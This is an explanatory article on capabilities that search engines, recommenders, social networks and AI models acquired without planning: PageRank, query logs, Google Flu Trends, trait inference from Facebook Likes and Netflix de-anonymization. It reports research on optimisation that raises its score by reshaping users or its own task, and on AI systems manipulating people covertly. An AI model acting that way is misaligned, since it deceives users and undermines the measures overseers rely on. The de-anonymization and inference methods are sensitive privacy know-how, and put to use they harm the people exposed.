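# Powerful information capabilities that arose as unplanned side effects: search engines, recommender systems, social networks and AI models

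## What counts as an unplanned information capability?

An unplanned information capability is an ability to learn about people or influence them that a system's builders did not intend to create. The best-known cases come from search engines, recommender systems and social networks, whose builders set out to find pages, suggest items and connect people. The companies running these services later became able to infer private facts about their users, track whole populations and shift opinions. AI models may also have unplanned capabilities, because their developers sometimes discover what a model can do only after training it.

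A search engine uses automated programs, called crawlers, to follow links from page to page and collect what they find. When someone types a query, the engine ranks the matching pages, shows the list and keeps the query in a log. A recommender system is software that predicts which items a person will choose or like and shows those items. Engineers often tune it to raise engagement, meaning measured user activity such as clicks, replies, shares and watch time. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) uses "recommender system" more broadly, to include navigation apps that suggest routes.

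A social network lets people keep a profile, link it to other people's profiles and share posts. Many networks use a feed algorithm, a recommender system that selects and orders the posts each user sees. A chronological feed instead shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, and researchers use it as the comparison in experiments. A language model is an AI model that developers train to predict text and then usually train further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Developers track the first stage with pretraining loss, which is lower when the model is better at predicting text it has not seen.

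The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) classifies the ranking of web search results as "narrow AI", meaning a system with one task or a few very similar ones, in contrast to general-purpose AI such as language models. The label is based on the designers' purpose. It doesn't cover what else an operator can do with a ranking system, its logs and its influence on what people read.

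### Capability, use and harm

A capability is something that a system, or whoever runs it, can reliably do, whether or not anyone uses it. For example, if a small-town library keeps a card for every loan, the librarian has the capability to find out who has been borrowing books about divorce. She uses it when she looks through the cards. This causes harm if she tells somebody's husband, but may do no harm if she only wants to know whether to order more books on the subject. The cards could also go unread for thirty years, so the absence of a scandal is poor evidence that a capability is missing.

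*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) proposes that a model has a capability to do something just when it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". The paper puts "tried" in quotation marks because it does not assume that models are agents. To test for a capability, a researcher has to choose situations in which the model could use it and decide what counts as success. In the paper's example, a man called Kevin may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. To find out, one shows him some of each and checks his answers. Testing him on vases from another dynasty would give weaker evidence, and how much weaker depends on how similar the vases are. Claims about platforms need to be made specific in the same way. "A social network can tell which of its users are depressed" means little until someone has specified which users,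 what record the guesses are checked against, and how often they are right.

Harding and Sharadin also separate what a model can do from what a person can do with it. A model might be unable to write malware by itself but still help inexperienced programmers write it. With the older systems, the capability usually belongs to the person using the system. For example, an analyst with a computer can use a log of search queries to answer questions, though the log can't do anything by itself. A definition limited to the software would therefore exclude most of what search companies became able to do.

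The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a hazard as an event or activity with the potential to cause harm, and risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. A capability can raise a risk even if no one intends harm. The same capability can also have both helpful and harmful uses. For example, a system that writes working code can also help someone write malware.

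### Intended, foreseen and foreseeable

Builders can stand in four different relations to what their system turns out to do.

- Intended: they wanted it. A town builds a footbridge so that people can cross the river, and people cross.
- Foreseen but not intended: they expected it and went ahead for other reasons. A doctor prescribes a hay fever tablet knowing that it will make the patient drowsy.
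- Foreseeable but not foreseen: a reasonable person in their position could have expected it, but they did not. A homeowner plants a willow over a drain, and some years later the roots block the pipe.
- Not foreseeable: nobody in their position could reasonably have expected it. A ship's captain in 1800 notes wind and ice every day to help with navigation, and two centuries later climate scientists use the logbook to reconstruct past weather.

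An unplanned capability is one that the system's builders were not aiming for when they built it. By that definition, the drowsiness and the blocked drain are both unplanned. In everyday speech, people often use "unintended" to mean "unexpected", which obscures the cases where builders knew about an effect and carried on. The sociologist Robert Merton avoided this confusion in his 1936 article on unanticipated consequences, but it spread through the social sciences some decades later.

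Some moral philosophers give considerable weight to the distinction between intended and merely foreseen effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes the principle that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even when causing the same harm as a means to that good would be wrong. The principle has critics. A separate distinction, between foreseeable and unforeseeable effects, is a common standard for assigning blame. It is harder to draw because it depends on what people could have known at the time, which is difficult to judge in hindsight, when almost everything looks obvious.

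AI researchers use the word "emergent" for capabilities on both sides of these distinctions. Bengio and colleagues reserve it for capabilities that arise unexpectedly in training and are hard to predict even with full information about the training set-up, which makes them close to unforeseeable by definition. In the other common sense, an emergent ability is absent in smaller models, present in larger ones, and seems to appear abruptly. Someone watching the right measurements might have foreseen an ability of that sort.

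### Three routes

By-product data is the records people leave by using a service, such as queries, clicks and Likes, which somebody later uses for another purpose. The service needs many of these records to work. For example, a search engine cannot answer a query without receiving it. But the records can also reveal things nobody collected them to find out, because they correlate with other facts about people. Suppose a shop has a list of everything its customers buy and knows that a few thousand of them have a new baby. An analyst can find out which purchases go with having a new baby, then identify likely parents among customers who never mentioned a baby, using only the purchase data the shop already has.

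Pedreschi and colleagues count this traceability among the features that set recommenders apart from older kinds of advice. An online platform keeps both the suggestion and the response, while a friend who recommends an album usually leaves no record. The researchers also point out that the big platforms own most of this data and rarely publish it, so largely only those companies can draw inferences from it, and outsiders have trouble checking what the companies can do.

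Optimisation can also produce unplanned capabilities, because a system tuned to one measure can come to affect something else. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a recommender whose score depends on predicting clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict, either by driving away those with hard-to-guess tastes or by changing what a given person wants. A change in what people want that results from a recommender's choices is called induced preference shift.

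Krueger and colleagues built a simple test of whether training would produce programs that improved their scores improperly, by making their own task easier. Each program had to guess two random numbers, each scattered around zero, so the right guess was zero for both. But guessing above 0.5 for one of them made the other less variable later on, and so easier to guess. Ordinary training produced programs that guessed properly. When the researchers added an outer loop that periodically replaced the worst-scoring fifth of the programs with copies of the best, the programs could end up making the high guess, even though the measure of success had not changed. An engineer might add such a loop just to get better results, without intending to influence anybody.

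In a simulated news service, recommenders trained with the same loop made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. This is evidence about how the loop can cause drift, not about any company's product, because the researchers designed the simulation to allow drift.

Optimisation can also have side effects that don't work through anyone's preferences. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a traffic simulation by Cornacchia and co-workers in which navigation apps could increase travel time and carbon emissions once enough drivers used them, even though each suggested route made sense for the driver who got it.

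Control over order is a source of influence in its own right. People tend to take what a list offers them first, so whoever arranges a list for millions of people can move some of them by rearranging it. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, turned this into a quantity:

$$P = \sup_{f \in F} \frac{1}{|U|} \sum_{u \in U} \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{dist}\left(z(u), z_f(u)\right)\right]$$

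Here *U* is the set of people using a service and *F* is the set of changes the firm could make to its algorithm. For each person *u*, *z(u)* is what that person does now, such as the hours they spend watching radical videos, and *z_f(u)* is what they would do under change *f*. The firm's performative power, *P*, is the largest distance between *z(u)* and *z_f(u)*, averaged over all users, that any available change could produce. *P* measures capability in the strict sense because it covers changes the firm could make but never has. Measuring the average effect of any single change gives a lower bound on *P*.

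Hardt and colleagues use performative power to separate learning from steering. A firm with little of it can do hardly better than predict people as they are, while a firm with a lot may profit by moving them towards behaviour that is easier to predict or to sell. In their theoretical model, the ability to personalise raises performative power and competition lowers it, and two firms offering perfect substitutes may have none. So ordering a list gives a firm little influence if readers can easily get another list elsewhere.

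Outsiders can also measure this quantity. For *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) wrote a browser extension that quietly rearranged search results at random to imitate updates to the search algorithm, and recorded the effect on tens of thousands of clicks. They did not need the search company's cooperation or any knowledge of its goals.

Real services mix the routes. Clicks train the recommender, the recommender sets the order, and the order shapes the next round of clicks.

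### Stated aims and later abilities

Deciding whether a capability was unplanned means comparing the builders' stated aims at the time with what the system was later shown to do. The aims can be found in papers, patents, launch announcements and any internal documents that have become public. The abilities need to be demonstrated, preferably by experiment. Suppose the library's founders wrote that the cards were for getting books back, and a clerk later used them to list everyone who had read about bankruptcy. The ability to produce that list was unplanned. Whether the founders foresaw it is a separate question that needs other evidence, such as a letter from a committee member who objected to the cards on privacy grounds.

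The comparison can show that an ability was not a declared aim, but it cannot prove that nobody wanted it, because people do not state all their aims and a company has reasons to leave out the unattractive ones. Whether an ability counts as unplanned also depends on the date. Once a company notices an ability and builds a product on it, that ability is intended in the next version of the system.

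Evidence about what designers intended cannot replace evidence about what their system does. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) ask how a system might manipulate people without its designers intending it. A language model can learn manipulative behavior from the human writing it imitates. A recommender tuned for engagement might recommend a very long video series, because people who have already spent hours on something tend to continue.

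Carroll and colleagues find that definitions of manipulation depend on incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would improve its score in training. Training may never find that behaviour, though, and the behaviour can also arise by chance without an incentive. In their usage, both designers and systems can have intent, and a system has it if it can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect its objective. They make no claim about machine minds, and they concede that researchers have not agreed how to measure intent. Covertness separates manipulation from persuasion, in which people know that someone is influencing them and accept it.

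Harm is difficult to judge in a different way, because it requires a comparison. If a feed has made someone's politics more extreme, that could mean more extreme than under a chronological feed, random posts, a competitor's product or no social network at all. Carroll and colleagues offer no neutral way to choose among these, and the choice can change the verdict on whether the feed did harm. The designers' intentions don't affect that verdict.

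In 2022, Google asked an engineer, Blake Lemoine, to check whether its language model LaMDA used discriminatory language, and he became convinced that the model was sentient. *Artificial Influence* (2023), a study of persuasion by AI, treats this as persuasion that Google never intended, so its definition of AI persuasion does not require intent. Human authors can also influence readers in ways they didn't intend. Upton Sinclair wrote his novel *The Jungle* to win support for socialism, but readers responded by demanding safer food.

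Google's model changed Lemoine's mind, although Google did not build it for that purpose. It would be a mistake to infer Google's purpose from this effect, or to infer from Google's purpose that the model could not change a mind. The second mistake is more likely with a large platform, because its staff can sincerely say that they never set out to influence anybody. Carroll and colleagues add that designers remain responsible for the safety of their systems even when the systems' behaviour is hard to predict.

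## What did search engines become able to learn from their users?

Search engines learn from the links people put on web pages and from records of what people search for. Google's founders planned from the start to use the links. Engineers later found most of the uses for search records, including correcting spelling, choosing advertisements and tracking flu.

### PageRank

By late 1997 the largest search engines covered about 100 million pages, but people still looked at only the first few dozen results. Matching words was a poor way to choose those results. In *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998), the paper that presented Google, Stanford students Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page reported that only one of the four leading commercial engines returned its own home page in the top ten when someone searched for its name.

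Their remedy was PageRank, a score for each page based on the links pointing to it. A link counts as a vote. A vote from a high-scoring page counts for more, and a page that links to many others splits its vote among them. Brin and Page took the idea from academic citation counts, though the mathematics is older. In 1895 Edmund Landau suggested a similar calculation for chess tournaments, where beating a strong player ought to count for more than beating a weak one. If pages *T₁* to *Tₙ* link to page *A*, the published formula is:

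$$PR(A) = (1-d) + d\left(\frac{PR(T_1)}{C(T_1)} + \dots + \frac{PR(T_n)}{C(T_n)}\right)$$

Here *C(T)* is the number of links leaving page *T*, and *d* is a "damping factor", usually 0.85. Each page's score depends on other pages' scores, so the computer starts with a guess, applies the formula to every page and repeats until the scores settle. Brin and Page could do this for 26 million pages in a few hours on a medium-sized workstation.

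They explained the score with a "random surfer" who keeps clicking on links at random, never goes back, and now and then gets bored and jumps to a random page. A page's PageRank is the probability that the surfer is on it. With *d* at 0.85, the surfer follows a link 85% of the time and jumps the other 15%. The paper mistakenly describes *d* as the chance of getting bored, which is 1 − *d*. It also fails to divide the formula's first term, (1 − *d*), by the number of pages, which is necessary for the scores to add up to one, as probabilities must.

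In an example web of three pages, a bakery links to a recipe and a flour mill, the recipe links to the mill, and the mill links back to the bakery. With the corrected formula, the mill scores about 0.40, the bakery 0.39 and the recipe 0.21. The bakery and the recipe have one incoming link each, but the bakery scores higher because its link comes from the mill, which has the highest score and links to no other page. The recipe gets only half of the bakery's vote because the bakery also links to the mill.

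People had made these links to help their readers, and most had probably never thought of a link as a vote. PageRank therefore relied on by-product data, but the capability was planned, because Brin and Page wanted the links for ranking pages. They also used the clickable words of a link, called anchor text, as a description of the page it led to. This allowed Google to return images, which contain no words to match, and pages that its crawler had never visited.

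Once links affected rankings, website owners began to buy and sell them. A paid link is weaker evidence that anyone thinks the page is worth reading. In December 2007, Google started actively penalising sites that sold links.

### What a query log records

In 2006 the internet company AOL published a sample of its search log for researchers. Each line held a user number, the query and the time, according to AOL's notes on the data. If the person clicked on a result, the line also gave the result's position in the list and the site it came from.

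The sample covered roughly 658,000 people over three months and was only about a third of one per cent of AOL's search data for the period, according to *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data*, a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog. AOL had replaced people's names with numbers, but it gave each person the same number throughout. Many people search for their own names, towns and illnesses. Reporters at *The New York Times* identified user 4417749 with the help of searches such as one for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia. AOL withdrew the file and called the release a mistake, but copies were already circulating.

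One search for a landscaper reveals very little about the person who made it. It was possible to identify someone because AOL had linked months of each user's searches for researchers who wanted to study things like personalisation.

Google's logs can contain more than AOL's sample did. According to Shoshana Zuboff's "The Discovery of Behavioral Surplus", a chapter in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Google can record many details with a query, including spelling, punctuation, phrasing, location and the time people spend on a page.

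### Spelling, translation and advertisements

An engineer can use a search log to correct spelling because people correct their own typing mistakes. Someone types "restarant", gets poor results and types "restaurant" a few seconds later. Once enough people have done this, a program can suggest the second spelling to anyone who types the first. It doesn't need a dictionary, so it can also handle the name of a singer who became famous last week. Zuboff lists spell checking, translation and voice recognition among the products Google developed with the help of its stored data.

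Clicks similarly help search engines rank results. If most people skip the first result and choose the third, the order is probably wrong. An engine with more users gets more of these corrections, which makes it hard for a small competitor to catch up. In September 2025 a US federal judge ordered Google to share some of its search index and user-interaction data with qualified competitors, though not its advertising data.

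For translation, the useful material was the text of web pages. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), three Google researchers, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, argued that computers had done so well at translation and speech recognition, which are harder than tasks such as sorting documents by topic, because people translate documents and caption broadcasts every day for their own reasons. This leaves many examples of the work that a program has to learn. By contrast, hardly anyone labels the nouns and verbs in a sentence unless a researcher pays them to.

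The translation programs of the time were simple. They combined a huge table of phrases and their possible translations with counts of how often short sequences of words appeared in billions or trillions of words of text. Such a program chooses "strong tea" over "powerful tea" because people write "strong tea" far more often. In 2006 Google released counts from a trillion words of web text, a million times the size of the Brown Corpus, an earlier collection. The web text was full of spelling mistakes and incomplete sentences, but Halevy and colleagues thought its size more than made up for them.

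A method that gives poor results with little data can sometimes work well with much more. Halevy and colleagues cite a program that removes an unwanted car or person from a photograph and fills the gap with pieces of other photographs. The program gave poor results when it had thousands of photographs to draw on, but the same algorithm worked quite well with millions. Someone who had tested it only on the smaller collection would have underestimated it.

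Queries can also supply general knowledge. A person who types "Apple Computer stock price" unwittingly provides evidence that companies have stock prices. The researcher Marius Paşca used queries like this, along with web pages, to list the attributes of thousands of kinds of things. In the lists that drew on query logs, about 90% of the top ten attributes were correct.

Predicting clicks on advertisements was the use that made Google rich. The company had at first charged advertisers according to how many people saw an ad. Under the later system, which Zuboff describes with the help of a 2006 Bloomberg article, Google gave the best position to the ad likely to earn it the most:

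$$\text{expected revenue per showing} = \text{price per click} \times \text{probability of a click}$$

Suppose two florists want the top ad position when someone searches for roses. One offers $2 a click and has a 1% chance of being clicked, while the other offers 50 cents and has a 6% chance. Showing the first ad is worth an average of 2 cents to Google and showing the second is worth 3 cents, so the florist who offered less gets the position. Google can estimate these chances from its logs, which record whether people clicked each time it showed an ad.

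### Zuboff's account of behavioural surplus

In Zuboff's account, Google originally stored the records of people's searches haphazardly and ignored them. Amit Patel, a Stanford graduate student, studied the logs and concluded that they could serve as a "broad sensor of human behavior". Engineers began using them to improve the search engine, and better results attracted more users, whose searches improved the results further. Zuboff considers this arrangement fair, since users got back the value of their data as a better service. She argues that advertising then changed what Google used the data for.

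Zuboff says the arrangement ended after the dot-com bubble burst in April 2000. Google had no reliable way to make money, and its investors were losing patience. Late that year the founders, who had publicly opposed advertising, asked their small advertising team to find more revenue. Google began using its records to match ads to people. Zuboff calls the data left over after a company has improved its service "behavioral surplus". She believes that turning this surplus into predictions about people, and selling those predictions, began a new form of capitalism.

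In 2003, three Google computer scientists filed a patent application describing ways to build a profile of a user from searches, pages viewed and other people's behaviour, even if the user had supplied no personal details. An advertiser could then show an ad for prostate cancer screening only to users whose profiles marked them as male and aged 45 or over. The inventors treated missing information as a problem to solve, including information that people had withheld for privacy reasons. This is good evidence that by 2003 Google's staff were deliberately trying to infer private facts.

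Other parts of the account are open to dispute, including the claim that Google regarded its logs as waste. Brin and Page wrote in 1998 that they wanted usage data for research, but that it was hard to get because companies considered it commercially valuable. Patel may have found new uses for the logs, but the founders already thought such records were worth having.

Zuboff's claim that Google used its early data entirely for users' benefit is also doubtful. Google was already licensing its search engine to portals such as Yahoo and selling a few ads linked to search terms, and both businesses benefited from better results. The formula for ranking ads doesn't require a profile of anyone, either. Google could estimate the chance of a click from how often people who typed "roses" had clicked on a florist's ad, without knowing anything else about the person searching. The formula alone can't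 show how much of Google's success came from personal data and how much from a good auction and a popular search engine.

The patent's inventors wrote of details that a system could presume or deduce, and warned that a profile might be inaccurate or out of date. A patent application doesn't have to include a test of how often such guesses are right. Zuboff nevertheless sometimes treats what the patent describes as something Google could already do well, as when she writes that it would now be possible to know what a particular person "was thinking, feeling, and doing".

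Zuboff's best-known anecdote has a similar weakness, as it is better evidence that Google could observe a whole country's attention almost minute by minute than that it could predict events. One morning, which she dates to April 2002, Google's staff found that the top query was "Carol Brady's maiden name". Searches had surged five times, always at 48 minutes past the hour. The staff worked out that the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?* had asked for the 1970s television character's maiden name, and that people had searched for it as the programme aired in successive time zones. Zuboff calls this predictive power, but the staff explained the surges afterwards, and Patel said that nobody could interpret them without knowing what else was going on in the world.

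### How Google Flu Trends worked

Google tried to turn that ability into a public health service with Google Flu Trends. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks flu through doctors who report what share of their patients' visits are for flu-like illness, but its weekly figures came out one to two weeks late. People may search for advice as soon as they feel ill, and Google gets the query immediately. Other researchers had already found signs of flu in Yahoo searches, in visits to a US health website and in clicks on a search advertisement in Canada.

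Google's engineers began with the 50 million most common queries in the United States between 2003 and 2008. They counted the weekly searches for each one in each state, then divided each count by the total searches from that state that week, so that general growth in searching would not look like an epidemic. They counted "indications of flu" and "flu indications" as separate queries. Unlike AOL, they kept no user ID numbers in their database.

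They then compared every query with the CDC's figures in each of nine regions, which meant fitting 450 million models. For each query and region, they fitted a model to 96 of the 128 weeks of CDC figures, used it to estimate the other 32, and measured how closely the estimates followed the CDC's figures. They did this four times, holding back a different 32 weeks each time. This gave each query 36 correlations across the nine regions. They applied a standard transformation that makes correlations easier to average, and used the average as the query's score.

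The engineers added together different numbers of the highest-scoring queries and found that the top 45 gave the best fit. All 45 seemed related to flu, although the selection had used no medical knowledge. Further down the top 100 were queries such as "high school basketball", because the basketball season coincides with the flu season.

The final model was short:

$$\mathrm{logit}(I(t)) = \alpha\,\mathrm{logit}(Q(t)) + \varepsilon, \qquad \mathrm{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

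*I(t)* is the share of doctor visits in week *t* that are for flu-like illness, and *Q(t)* is the share of searches that use one of the 45 queries. The number *α* describes how strongly the two are related, and *ε* is the error. The logit function converts proportions to a scale with no upper or lower limit, which keeps the estimated share of visits between 0% and 100%. The engineers used one value of *α* for the whole country.

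The engineers tested their flu model on 42 weeks of data that they had not used to build it. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures, and at least 0.92 in every region. In Utah, the one state for which they had separate data, the correlation was 0.90. Google could produce an estimate about a day after the searches, one to two weeks ahead of the official reports. The engineers said that the system could not replace ordinary surveillance, and that an event such as the recall of a popular cold remedy might set off a false alarm.

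The data behind Flu Trends was a by-product of people looking up their coughs and fevers, but Google extracted flu estimates from it deliberately, years after it was first able to count searches. Building, tuning and validating the model took about a year, according to the New York Academy of Sciences' *Epidemiologists Tackle Influenza with Data*, which quotes one of the people who did it. They also needed years of official CDC figures to tell which queries rose and fell with flu.

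### Why the estimates failed

The 2009 swine flu pandemic began outside the usual flu season, and Flu Trends missed it completely. Google's engineers revised the model that year. In February 2013 *Nature* reported that Flu Trends' estimate of the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness was more than double the CDC's. Flu Trends had also overestimated the share by more than 50% in the 2011–12 season.

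Researchers at Northeastern University, Harvard and the University of Houston analyzed the failure in a 2014 paper and found that Flu Trends had overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Weeks with large errors tended to follow one another, and the size of the errors varied with the season, so ordinary statistical methods could have removed some of them.

The researchers blamed the original model's failure on how Google had chosen its queries. With 50 million candidate queries and only 1,152 official data points to match, some queries were bound to fit well by chance or because they were popular in winter. The researchers called the result "part flu detector, part winter detector". Searches about high school basketball had matched the flu data, which should have been a warning. A model that partly detects winter will look excellent until flu arrives in spring.

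They attributed the later errors to Google's repeated changes to its search engine. Its official blog reported 86 changes in June and July 2012 alone. In 2011 Google had begun to suggest related searches, so someone looking up flu might get a suggestion to search for flu treatments. In 2012 it started to show possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough", which may have led more of them to look up the difference between a cold and flu. Flu Trends assumed that a given amount of flu would always produce about the same share of flu searches, but Google's product team was changing that share.

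The evidence for this explanation is suggestive. Searches for flu treatments, and for ways to tell a cold from flu, rose and fell with Flu Trends' errors. But Google had never published the 45 queries, so the researchers used a public tool that covered only the country as a whole, and they could not rebuild the model to test the idea directly. Frightening news coverage in the winter of 2012–13, the more common explanation, may have contributed by making healthy people search for flu, but it can't account for overestimates that began more than a year earlier.

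The ability was also weaker than the first results suggested. Correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, so an estimate that was always twice the true figure would have a perfect correlation of 1. Flu also changes fairly gradually, so old figures are a good guide to the present. The 2014 researchers found that a projection from three-week-old CDC data was more accurate than Flu Trends.

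They compared the average size of the errors made by three methods:

| Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends alone | 0.486 |
| Older CDC figures, adjusted for the season | 0.311 |
| Both together, with corrections for Flu Trends' recent errors | 0.232 |

The combined method had less than half the error of Flu Trends alone. It also had about a quarter less error than the CDC figures alone, which is a fairer measure of what the searches added. The searches gave Google some information about flu that the CDC did not yet have, but much less than a correlation of 0.97 seemed to imply.

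The researchers' main proposed fix was the combined method. They also wanted Google to recalibrate the model continually as new official figures arrived, and to publish enough aggregate data for outsiders to check it. Google announced some changes of its own in October 2013, and in 2015 it stopped publishing the estimates.

Other researchers kept working with search data. By 2024, one group was combining queries from the Chinese search engine Baidu with official surveillance to predict flu-like illness, and another was using online job searches to follow the labour market during the COVID-19 pandemic. The 2014 researchers had expected search data to be most useful for filling gaps in official statistics. They suggested using it to track flu very locally, which the CDC could not practically do across the country.

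## What did social networks become able to infer about individuals?

Google used search records to estimate how many people in a region had flu. Social networks keep lasting profiles of their users, which makes it easier to draw conclusions about individuals. Facebook added its Like button in 2009 to let users show approval of a friend's post without writing a comment, and a year later it put the button on the pages of bands, brands and causes. The friend list recorded whom a user knew and whose posts they might want to see. People could use both features without mentioning their religion, sexuality or intelligence. But people who share a trait often share tastes and friends, so an analyst can guess a good deal about a user from by-product data such as Likes and friend lists.

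### Predicting traits from Likes

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, tested how much an analyst could guess about people's private traits from their Facebook Likes. None of the three worked for Facebook. Their data came from myPersonality, Stillwell's Facebook app for psychological tests. The 58,466 American volunteers in the study had used the app to share their profiles, test scores and Likes, with an average of 170 Likes each.

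The researchers began with a table that had a row for each volunteer and a column for each of 55,814 Likes. They entered a 1 where the volunteer had liked the item and a 0 everywhere else. Only about 10 million of the 3.3 billion cells held a 1.

With that many columns, a model can easily find matches that are due to chance, as Flu Trends did with its 50 million queries. The researchers therefore compressed the table using singular-value decomposition, which finds patterns of Likes that tend to occur together. This replaced each person's 55,814 entries with 100 numbers, called components, which measured how closely the person's Likes followed each pattern. For a few traits, including sexual orientation, the researchers had fewer volunteers, so they kept only 30 components.

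They then used regression to find a weight for each component. For a yes-or-no trait, the model had this form:

$$\mathrm{logit}(p) = \alpha + \beta_1 C_1 + \dots + \beta_{100} C_{100}$$

Here *p* is the estimated probability that a person has the trait, *C₁* to *C₁₀₀* are the person's components, *β₁* to *β₁₀₀* are the weights, and *α* is a constant. For age and other numerical traits, the right-hand side estimated the number directly. The researchers fitted the model on nine tenths of the volunteers and tested it on the remaining tenth, using a different tenth for each test.

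To make these inferences, the researchers needed some people whose traits they already knew. They took politics and religion from Facebook profiles and drug use from surveys, and judged ethnicity by looking at profile pictures. They counted a man as gay if his profile said he was interested only in men.

For yes-or-no traits they measured success with a score called AUC, on which random guessing gets 50% and a perfect model gets 100%.

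| What the model had to tell apart | AUC |
|---|---|
| African Americans and white Americans | 95% |
| Men and women | 93% |
| Gay and heterosexual men | 88% |
| Democrats and Republicans | 85% |
| Christians and Muslims | 82% |
| Gay and heterosexual women | 75% |
| People whose parents did or did not separate before they were 21 | 60% |

Among the numerical traits, the model predicted age most accurately, with a correlation of 0.75 between predicted and actual ages. It was least accurate on satisfaction with life, where the correlation was 0.17.

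Few people had Likes that explicitly revealed the trait being predicted. Fewer than 5% of the gay users, for example, had liked an explicitly gay group, so the model had to combine many weak clues, such as a Like for Britney Spears. Liking curly fries was among the best predictors of high intelligence, though the two have no apparent connection. People who want to keep a trait private therefore cannot tell which Likes to avoid. Even avoiding all of them might not be enough, since Kosinski and colleagues cite earlier research in which a person's position in a network of Facebook friends predicted their sexual orientation.

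Facebook Likes were public by default at the time, so anyone who could collect them and find enough volunteers to train a model could use them to infer personal traits. Kosinski and colleagues expected search queries and shopping records to reveal similar information. Language models can now infer personal facts from ordinary writing.

### What the 88% means

The AUC of 0.88 for gay men means that if someone picks one gay man and one heterosexual man at random, there is an 88% chance that the model gives the gay man the higher score. It does not mean that 88% of the model's guesses were right. Outside a study, an analyst would not be given pairs of men known to include exactly one gay man.

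The difference matters most when a trait is rare. Suppose that 5% of people have some trait, that a model for it has an AUC of 88%, and that the scores of people with and without it follow bell curves of equal width. The averages of the two curves must then be about 1.66 standard deviations apart. If the analyst sets the threshold low enough to catch 80% of the people who have the trait, it will also catch about 20.6% of those who don't. The precision, meaning the share of flagged people who really have the trait, is:

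$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.80}{0.05 \times 0.80 + 0.95 \times 0.206} \approx 0.17$$

In a group of 1,000 people, the analyst flags 40 of the 50 who have the trait and 196 who don't, so about five in six of the flags are wrong. In the study, 4.3% of the men counted as gay. At that rate, the share of correct flags would fall to about 15%.

A stricter threshold makes the guesses more accurate but flags fewer people. If the analyst accepts finding only a fifth of the people with the trait, the same model flags 10 of them and about 6 people without it, a precision of 63%. Common traits are also easier to predict. With equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, an AUC of 85% would mean classifying about 77% of people correctly.

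Whether 17% is good enough depends on the use. A shop posting vouchers might be satisfied, because only 5% of a random mailing would reach the right people. But Kosinski and colleagues warn that even an incorrect prediction could endanger someone's freedom or life, and a model that flags five wrong people for each right one could harm many people this way.

The study also tested its model of sexual orientation only on people whose profiles stated whom they were interested in. People with the most to lose from exposure may well have left that field blank. Their Likes could differ from those of people who filled it in, so the 88% figure might not apply to them.

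### Judging personality

Psychologists commonly describe personality with five traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Kosinski and colleagues predicted openness from Likes with a correlation of 0.43. When people took the personality test twice, their two openness scores correlated at only 0.50, so the researchers concluded that Likes were roughly as informative as the test. This comparison makes Likes look more informative than they are, because the test had just 20 questions and was not very reliable. *Toward Psychoinformatics* explains that a correlation of 0.40 between Likes and a personality test means they share 16% of their variance, which leaves most of the differences between people unexplained.

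Wu Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell then compared computer predictions with the judgements of people who knew the volunteers. *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015) used 86,220 volunteers who had answered a 100-item questionnaire about themselves. Predictions from Likes had a correlation of 0.56 with these answers, compared with 0.49 for the judgements of Facebook friends. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the computer needed ten Likes to be more accurate than a coworker and 70 to be more accurate than a close friend. Stanford University (2015) reported that only spouses came close to the computer's accuracy.

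The comparison favoured the computer in one respect, because the researchers had fitted its model to thousands of people's answers to the questionnaire, while the friends had no such training. A friend who correctly disagreed with someone's mistaken view of himself would also be scored as less accurate. But the researchers also checked the predictions against things such as substance use and physical health, and for some of these the computer did better than people's own ratings of their personalities.

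Most computer predictions have been less accurate. *Digital data and personality* (2024) combined 42 studies of predictions from many kinds of digital data and found an average correlation of 0.30 with people's own ratings. In a separate set of studies, the correlations for human judges ranged from 0.38 for neuroticism to 0.57 for openness. The computers and humans in this review were mostly judging different people, so Youyou's study is the fairer comparison. But its result came from an unusually large collection of Likes, and a few posts shouldn't be expected to give the same accuracy.

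### Finding people in the Netflix data

Records of people's tastes can also reveal who they are. In October 2006, two months after AOL released its search log, Netflix offered $1 million for an improvement to its recommender system. To help contestants, it published about 100 million film ratings, without names, from 480,189 subscribers, roughly an eighth of its customers. Netflix told customers that even if they knew all their own ratings, they probably couldn't find themselves in the data, because it had published only a sample and altered some entries.

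Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that this was wrong. They assumed that a snoop knows a few films that somebody has rated, with approximate ratings and dates. Their program compares these with every record in the data and gives each record a score. Agreement about an obscure film counts for more than agreement about a popular one, because fewer people have seen it. The program accepts the best match only if it stands clearly ahead of the next best:

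$$w_i = \frac{1}{\log n_i}, \qquad \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sigma} \geq 1.5$$

Here *w_i* is the weight given to film *i*, *n_i* is the number of subscribers who rated it, *s₁* and *s₂* are the two highest scores, and *σ* is the standard deviation of all the scores. A film with 100 ratings therefore counts two and a half times as much as one with 100,000.

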